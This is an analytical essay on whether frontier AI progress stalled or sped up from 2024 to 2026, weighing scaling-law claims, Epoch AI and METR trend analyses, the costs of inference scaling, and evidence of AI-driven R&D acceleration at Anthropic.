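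Testing Sutskever's claim properly would require plotting the prediction error of successive base models (models after pre-training and before any further training) against the compute used to train them. Outsiders had no such data in 2024, but OpenAI published some of it two years later. According to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, the company showed how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and suggested that other developers do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing prediction error. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The improvement is evidence against a complete plateau in pre-training, but it doesn't show whether each gain took more compute than the scaling law predicts.

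OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and presented it as its last model without built-in reasoning. The company had already found another way to improve its models, having released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months before the reports of a plateau. Obsolete therefore distinguished a likely plateau in pre-training from an unlikely wall for deep learning in general.

There were good reasons to be cautious about the new method. OpenAI's chart of o1's results showed accuracy rising in a straight line, but compute was on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. The axis also omitted the actual amounts of compute. OpenAI charged six times as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. Obsolete warned that a model able to do advanced research might cost more than the researchers it replaced, and expected capabilities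 to keep improving, though more slowly than over the previous dozen years.

Even that moderate forecast seems to have been too pessimistic about the next year. When Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's trend from September 2024, their forecast was slightly below the actual results. By Epoch AI's measure, progress had sped up during 2024, shortly before people said it had stopped. Users noticed improvements too. In the Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the leading American model was rated 1,405 in February 2025, and the top rating had reached 1,503 by March 2026. If the ratings work like those in chess, voters should prefer the newer model about 64% of the time. Stanford HAI warns that companies may partly be adapting their models to the Arena, so some of this gain could come from models getting better at pleasing its voters.

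### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. People had waited more than two years for a model with that name, and its answers weren't obviously better than those of the models they were already using. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

But the name GPT-5 suggested a much larger training run than OpenAI had done. Transformer, a publication about AI, explains that earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than its predecessor. The disappointment with GPT-5 therefore couldn't show that a much bigger training run would fail, because OpenAI hadn't attempted one. OpenAI would presumably have done so if it had thought that was the best use of its GPUs, so it may have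 expected more from other uses.

Observers were implicitly judging progress by the size of the step from one flagship model to the next, which depends heavily on how often a company releases models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, each of which delivered part of the improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. This estimate is sensitive to their modelling, but it is far from indicating a stall.

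Anyone who concluded from GPT-5's reception that models were no longer getting much better was wrong within months. Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than three times as long, even by the least favourable of METR's recalculations. Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to two and a half doublings of the time horizon in about a year.

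### Two reports from Stanford

Recent versions of the claim are narrower. In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly. Part of her evidence is that small new models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier.

When a small model beats an older, much larger one, that is a good argument against judging models by their size or regulating them by their training compute. It shows that methods have improved, but not that scaling is dying, because a larger model trained with the same new methods might be better still. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, which would make better methods a reason to use more compute. To show that scaling is dying, researchers would have to hold the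 method fixed and find that its returns to compute have fallen below what the scaling law predicts.

Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind the November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel argues that good training data that developers haven't already used is getting scarce, and that the computing power for frontier models has become too expensive. The panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

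Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) had stated on its overview page, "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating." The two projects belong to the same institute, but their headlines appear to disagree.

The AI100 panel and the AI Index mostly address different things. The panel is judging the method of building systems with ever more data and compute. The AI Index compares benchmark scores with human performance, whatever method produced them. A method can run into limits while scores continue to rise, as happened after Orion.

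The AI100 panel doesn't claim that progress has stalled either. Its 12 takeaways, reproduced by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, begin with the limits of scaling and end with the panel's description of the past five years' pace as unprecedented. The panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if that pace continues.

The evidence in the AI Index is strong enough to rule out a plateau in 2025. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI. But the word "accelerating" needs more than a rising score, as OSWorld shows. Suppose that agents improve at a perfectly steady pace on the logistic scale behind the ECI, and that one year's improvement takes them from 12% to 66.3%:

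| Year | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | |
| 2 | 12% | 11 |
| 3 | 66.3% | 54 |
| 4 | 97% | 30 |

The scores seem to rise sharply in the third year and slow in the fourth, although the underlying pace never changes. Scores on a benchmark change fastest when models are in the middle of its range, and surveys tend to feature the benchmarks whose scores changed most. The AI Index also reports some results as percentages of a human baseline, which makes them hard to compare with raw scores. It says that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. The raw scores it lists for two leading models from late 2025 are about 76% and 77%.

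The two reports could still conflict later. If reasoning is now the main source of improvement, further progress depends on its returns, and the o1 chart suggests that these also diminish as compute grows. Moving from longer training to longer reasoning eases the shortage of data much more than the shortage of GPUs.

### How much does the record prove?

The sceptics were right that gains from larger pre-training runs had become less visible, that models remained unreliable in ways their best results wouldn't suggest, and that companies were changing their methods. The mistake was to infer from problems with one source of progress that the whole field was in trouble. That inference is valid only if nothing else can make up the difference, and the people who made it rarely argued that nothing could.

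Past failed predictions aren't enough to show whether the next claim that deep learning has stalled will be wrong too. Any trend that eventually ends will have outlasted earlier predictions of its end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to dismissing such claims in 2024, when he said that there had been arguments against scaling at every stage and that he had "seen the story happen for enough times" to expect it to continue.

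Predictions that deep learning had stalled have a better record than people remember. People remember a famous essay that announced a wall just before GPT-4, but soon forget a correct warning that one technique was nearing its limits. They also tend to forget optimistic predictions that failed. Altman told his staff in May 2024 that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. After conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla had the impression that people there had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

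The four failed claims all fell within the same six years of growth, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. If a lasting stall had a 10% chance of starting in any given year, the field would still have a 53% chance of getting through six years without one. With a 20% chance each year, it would have a 26% chance. The record is therefore compatible with a considerable risk of a stall in the next few years, and estimates of that risk have to rest mainly on evidence about data, chips and new methods.

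Progress in neural networks has also really stalled before. Thompson and colleagues recount that Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, noticed in 1960 that adding connections soon overwhelmed an ordinary computer. By the end of that decade, researchers knew that deeper networks could get around some of the limits of the early designs, but they abandoned much of the work because computers were too slow. Hardware improved about 50,000-fold over the following decades, but deep learning was still too slow for large-scale use as late as 2009. Then researchers moved it to GPUs, which made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. That year AlexNet, a network trained on two GPUs in under a week, won the ImageNet competition and started the current run of progress.

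## Did progress speed up in 2024?

Progress almost certainly sped up in 2024, on the measures that go back far enough to show it. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both rose about twice as fast after early 2024 as before. But these measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, and people disagree about what caused the change and whether AI companies can repeat it.

### How to find a break in a trend

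The simplest description of steady progress is a single straight line, score = a + b × t, where t is the date. To describe progress that changes pace once, we need two straight lines that meet at some date τ:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ, when the last term is zero, and b + c afterward. A computer tries many dates for τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

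Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero gives the single line back. So a better fit proves nothing until we know how much better it has to be. One common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a fee for every extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. The break adds two parameters, c and τ. With 20 models, the joined lines score better only if they reduce S by more than 26%; with 100 models, the threshold is 9%. Frontier models are scarce, so any claim about them needs fairly strong evidence.

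The other approach is to hide some of the data, fit both descriptions to the rest and see which one predicts the hidden part better. Parameters that fit only noise will make the predictions worse.

### A doubling that just missed the threshold

Ho and colleagues used a cruder rule. They fitted two joined lines to the frontier and counted an acceleration if the second slope was more than twice the first. The break fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below their threshold.

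Missing the threshold of 2 matters little, since 2 is only a round number. Under their fitted relation between capability and time horizon, the two slopes correspond to time horizons that double every 6.4 and 3.3 months.

The test's reliability is a bigger worry. Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only about 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it hadn't. Someone who thought an acceleration was 50% likely should then raise that to about 72% after a positive result. Ho and colleagues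 therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI did that further study in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

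| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or constant with one change, whichever has the better BIC |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
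| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Since Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon first, even the "exponential" curve there means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later scores. It then added one more observation to the window and repeated the process. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window. A much shorter horizon would hardly test a forecast, and a much longer one would leave too few forecasts to check.

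Some rankings could depend on a single outlier model, so Epoch AI also dropped observations and checked whether the top-ranked curve changed. Any curve that ranked above the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress accelerated rather than following a single line from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best.

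This is better evidence than the April 2024 break, because the curves were tested on scores that weren't used to fit them. But the best-performing curve relies on sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning, a division somebody chose in hindsight because it seemed to matter. No forecaster could have used it in June 2024, because nobody had released a reasoning model yet.

Several of the curves that keep getting steeper also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. This uncertainty matters a lot for forecasts, because the reasoning split implies that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, while the exponential and hyperbolic curves imply that it is still speeding up.

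A follow-up from September 2026 favours the single change. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. (METR has since reported a further speed-up at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).)

### Why April, when reasoning models came in September?

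The first reasoning models came out five months after the break that Ho and colleagues found, which is awkward if reasoning caused the speed-up.

The test's use of joined lines may partly explain why the break appears so early. In Epoch AI's follow-up, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Two joined lines can't jump, so they can only approximate a jump by starting to rise before it happens. If we extend Epoch AI's reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A test with joined lines could therefore report a break in spring 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

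However, the scores suggest that something did change earlier. These are the non-reasoning models at the two ends of Epoch AI's line and one in between:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The non-reasoning frontier gained 0.3 points in the first year and 11.1 in the second. Without GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, the second-year gain is still 9.3 points. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, but if its true score were 120.8, the bottom of its 90% interval, the gains would be 5.7 and 11.1 points, and the pace would still have nearly doubled.

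The average of 6 points a year combines a slow year and a fast one. The fast year began before reasoning models existed, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the acceleration. The acceleration also looks larger because 2023 was slow. After GPT-4, the best published models barely improved for almost a year, so even a return to the normal pace would have looked like a speed-up.

### METR's doubling times

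The time horizon also has a slow 2023. METR estimated 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the version released that November. Its table from January 2026 gives these doubling times, in days:

| Models included | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 196 days match the familiar figure of about seven months. Because the periods overlap, the contrast between earlier and later progress is larger than the rows show. The rows are also based on few models. Only 11 models set a record on the new suite, and some of those were from 2023.

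Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look 20% faster. The models hadn't changed, but METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, people had done only 5 under timed conditions, so METR used estimated times for the other 26.

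In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had slightly exaggerated the trend. It had been fitting its success curves with a penalty on steepness, which made every curve too shallow. This pushed the 50% time horizon up for strong models and down for weak ones. According to METR, the correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

METR gave no new doubling time with the correction, but the effect must be small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day pace. It lengthens the doubling time to roughly 93 days when spread from the start of 2024 to late 2025.

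If the frontier time horizon had grown at its long-run rate since the original GPT-4, it would have reached a little under two hours by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had an estimated time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in the January table, about ten months ahead of the old trend. The speed-up therefore more than made up for a slow 2023. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve, and the estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain by a factor of two. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

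### What changed?

Epoch AI names three changes that happened within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and models began to write out reasoning steps and use more compute for each answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. When the problems are hard, models learn to work through intermediate steps because doing so succeeds more often. Those steps are text the model has to generate, so longer reasoning uses more inference compute. The three causes are therefore parts of one process, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

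In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had trained it from. He plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the length of its answers in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The scores rose in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. He then measured how far below that line the older model scored at its own answer length. He attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

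| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics olympiad qualifier) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These results come from a single pair of models, and Ord grants that the straight line can't continue to 100%. The division is also a little artificial. The older model couldn't have made good use of thirty times as many tokens, so without the training there would have been far less to gain from longer answers. His percentages are more useful for understanding how companies pay for the improvement than what caused it. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for a longer answer every time someone asks a question.

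### Is it a gain that runs out?

Ord argues that the new source of progress was cheap only at first. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Another step of the same size would bring the total to 900 times, and customers won't pay for many such steps.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and the one after that to 1,100.

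Scaling up reinforcement learning also seems to improve performance less than letting models give longer answers. Ord (2025) concluded in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from allowing models to think for longer. His main evidence was OpenAI's chart of o1's results on a mathematics exam. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

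If he is right, the speed-up of 2024 was temporary, and progress should slow as costs rise. He expected this to happen gradually. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, he predicted only a slight slowdown that year, because companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that costs can rise for a harmless reason: larger tasks take more work, for people as well as models. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $5. If this year's model does eight-hour tasks for $40, the cost per task has risen eightfold but is still 5% of the $800 the person would charge. The next model could repeat this increase and still cost 5% as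 much as a person. If this year's model needs $400 instead, its cost has risen from 5% to 50% of the human price, and another such increase would make it more expensive than the person. Greenblatt would count only the second case as inference scaling.

He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, except for some advances, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably came from spending much more relative to human cost. But the graphs in his post use invented data, as he makes clear, so they illustrate the distinction without showing which kind of progress happened.

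One reader suggested checking whether the cost of METR's tasks is doubling faster than the time horizon, which would mean that the cost per hour of human work is rising. In the forum discussion of *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord said he had noticed costs rising even per hour, but wasn't sure what to make of it. Greenblatt answered that METR's cost curves only show what happens when somebody cuts an agent off early. An agent given its budget at the start would probably do better. The check doesn't settle the matter without data from agents working to a budget.

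Prices are better evidence against a lasting inference cost burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds. At the estimated rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

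These savings may come partly from small models trained to imitate larger ones. Such small models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's chart has an unlabelled axis, and notes that better training methods can make the slope much steeper. It points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute.

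That last point seems the most damaging to Ord's view, because if extra inference compute had been enough, companies could have given it to their 2023 models. Still, Ord identified a factor, cost, that neither the ECI nor the time horizon adjusts for. A better result counts in full even if it cost thirty times as much to achieve. At a fixed price per task, the speed-up in 2024 was presumably smaller and came later, as the price of reasoning fell.

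### Does the speed-up survive its objections?

The most important limitation is that Epoch AI's three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI itself warns. Companies have deliberately worked on both subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The measures also overlap, since FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

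METR says on its page of current time horizons that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields. Those trends show that models are improving in these fields, but not whether they began to improve faster in 2024.

Ordinary work is even harder to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, while people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the time horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI is much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that it grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. The OpenAI data start too late to show whether progress sped up in 2024, but they make it risky to assume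 that a faster trend on benchmarks meant a faster trend everywhere.

Progress on WeirdML V2 may not have sped up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that training caused the acceleration elsewhere, we would expect none here. The result fits this explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes the earlier rate of progress hard to estimate.

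The time horizon has its own problem, because Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, and by December o1 had reached about 40. The frontier therefore moved through that range just when progress seemed to speed up, so some of the apparent speedup was probably not real.

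Later models are a cleaner test because they started above that range. METR's January table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days. Cutting the 320 minutes by the full 20% lengthens the doubling time to 130 days, still much shorter than 196. The illusion can explain part of the rapid progress in 2024, but not the faster pace that followed.

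Finally, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. If the models inside AI companies improve by a steady 10 points a year and the companies release one model a year, the best public model is on average 5 points behind the best internal one. With monthly releases, it is less than half a point behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore gives the public frontier an extra 4.6 points, although the internal models are improving no faster. A period with many releases also supplies more data points, so it can dominate a fitted curve.

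Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing straight lines between consecutive record-setting models and reading off a value for every day. Each month then counts equally, however many releases it contains, and the frontier no longer stays flat between records. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This helps because testing more models makes it more likely that one of them scores high by luck. If errors on the ECI have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best of ten equally good models will score about 2.8 points too high on average, compared with 1 point for the best of two. The acceleration appeared in every version of the analysis. Even without these precautions, a one-off gain of a few points from luck couldn't have kept the ECI rising at 14 points a year for nearly two years.

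## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

Public models showed no second speed-up through September 2026. GPT-5 Pro had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, at 150.3, and eleven months later the highest score was 162.5. That is a gain of 13.3 points a year, slightly less than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the whole period since the first reasoning models. The argument for a new acceleration comes mostly from Anthropic and relies on models it hadn't released.

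The public frontier may have risen above its earlier trend that autumn. In November, Epoch AI's dashboard showed a top score of 174, while a line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 Pro's score would have reached only about 165.5. The gap of about 8.5 points equals roughly seven months of progress at that rate and is well beyond the usual error of about 3 points. But the frontier would have had to gain 11.5 points in under three months, more than three times its earlier pace. That looks more like a jump than a steeper trend, and we can't tell from one high score whether the next models will keep improving as fast.

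The index is also least reliable at the top. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can change older models' scores, and a score from November isn't strictly comparable with those in a September table. Saturation makes this worse because, on the logistic curve behind the index, a rise from 97% to 99% on a benchmark counts for about as much capability as a rise from 50% to 75%. On a test of 100 questions, the smaller rise takes only two more right answers, compared with 25 for the larger one, so a couple of badly worded questions can change the best model's score a lot.

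### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The same problem came up earlier in the year with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose time horizon METR could only put at 16 hours or more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses how far the model rose above the previous trend. At the normal rate of 15 points a year, two months of progress is 2.5 points and eight months is 10.

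Suppose, then, that a model lands 7.5 points above a line that has been rising at 15 points a year. This could be a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old pace. Or the pace could have doubled six months earlier, with no release in between to show it. The two explanations differ only in what they imply about later models:

| Months after the model | Points above the old line after a one-off jump | Points above the old line if the pace doubled |
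|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

One model can't show a new trend. Each score has an error of about 3 points, so even a second model four months later might not settle whether there is one.

At the time, it was reasonable to guess that the jump was a one-off. Forecasting AI Futures cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models called Capybara, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute for Mythos Preview, later models should improve more slowly as compute returns to its trend, though perhaps still faster than before. The post also warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

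### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on what happened next is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

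Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, called the AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement, which drew on evidence it couldn't publish, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the people on the project held this view, but some still disagreed, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries METR's summary in German on uncutnews.ch. METR considered a clear acceleration surprising in principle because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a faster pace would probably require a remarkable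 increase in some other input.

The estimate is less certain than its 95% interval suggests. When METR varied the choices in its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

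The estimated acceleration depends as much on the pace before October 2025 as on the pace after it. The LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses a new trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an old one of about 15. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year, the same recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.6.

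Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, so its own scores may rise quickly while the best score overall rises no faster than before. This would explain why the public frontier was still following its earlier trend in September. It also means that the frontier could later rise faster without any company speeding up, if the fastest-improving company took the lead.

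Total revenue growth at frontier AI companies has sped up, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown at a roughly steady rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that total revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to account for more of the revenue.

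METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. These possibilities are hard for outsiders to weigh because nobody has a good measure of practical effects that goes back to 2024.

### What the unreleased models add

METR's data included three models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended in July, August to September, and September to October. They came months after Mythos Preview, late enough that the data should begin to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace.

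Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they keep moving further from the old trend line. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had also been rising. The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put it at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. Infobae explains that METR got 1.9 because it added the newer, unreleased models.

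A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its old value. If the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers need to make use of a better model, it rises to 1.69 times. These are one forum user's fits to a published graph with large error bars, but they show how much depends on the shape one assumes:

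| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The estimates share much of their data, so their agreement on some acceleration is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be. Still, a one-off jump with no later change looks unlikely. More plausibly, the new pace is either about 1.5 times the old one or twice it. dprkay guesses that both figures are right for different dates, with 1.5 times for much of 2026 and twice only recently.

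Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At 29 points a year, that's about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks they are different versions of models that Anthropic did release, built on the same pre-training. If so, the evidence that the faster pace is continuing depends even more on the last one or two models.

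The gap between internal and public models can be much longer than three weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. When such delays get longer, public data understate the pace of progress. Suppose a company's best public model is one month behind its best internal model at the start of a year and four months behind at the end. Outsiders see only nine months of the company's progress during that year. Even if the company were improving its models a third faster than before, the public trend would look steady.

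Mixing release dates with training dates can also make progress seem to accelerate. Suppose a company always releases its models three months after training them. If a graph uses release dates for old models but training dates for the newest ones, 15 months of progress will appear to fit into the last 12, and the pace will seem to rise by 25% even though it hasn't changed. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of date for every model.

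### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, other factors would account for the remaining 20% of the increase, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. Growth in Anthropic's training compute contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but growth at a constant rate can't explain why progress was faster in the second period. The finding covers only training compute, and a company can also buy more GPUs to try out ideas.

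Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Their finding conflicts with METR's 80% only if those inputs are things like staff, data and experiment compute. If the money was spent on running AI systems that do research, Imas and Garicano may be attributing to spending the same gains that METR attributes to AI.

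Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises one argument against the other explanations: a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but wouldn't have sustained it for so long. This is right about changes that take effect all at once, because they raise scores only once. It's less convincing for changes whose benefits arrive gradually. A new training method that took two years to have its full effect could raise the pace for the whole of METR's one-year period, and so could a lasting increase in the rate of hiring.

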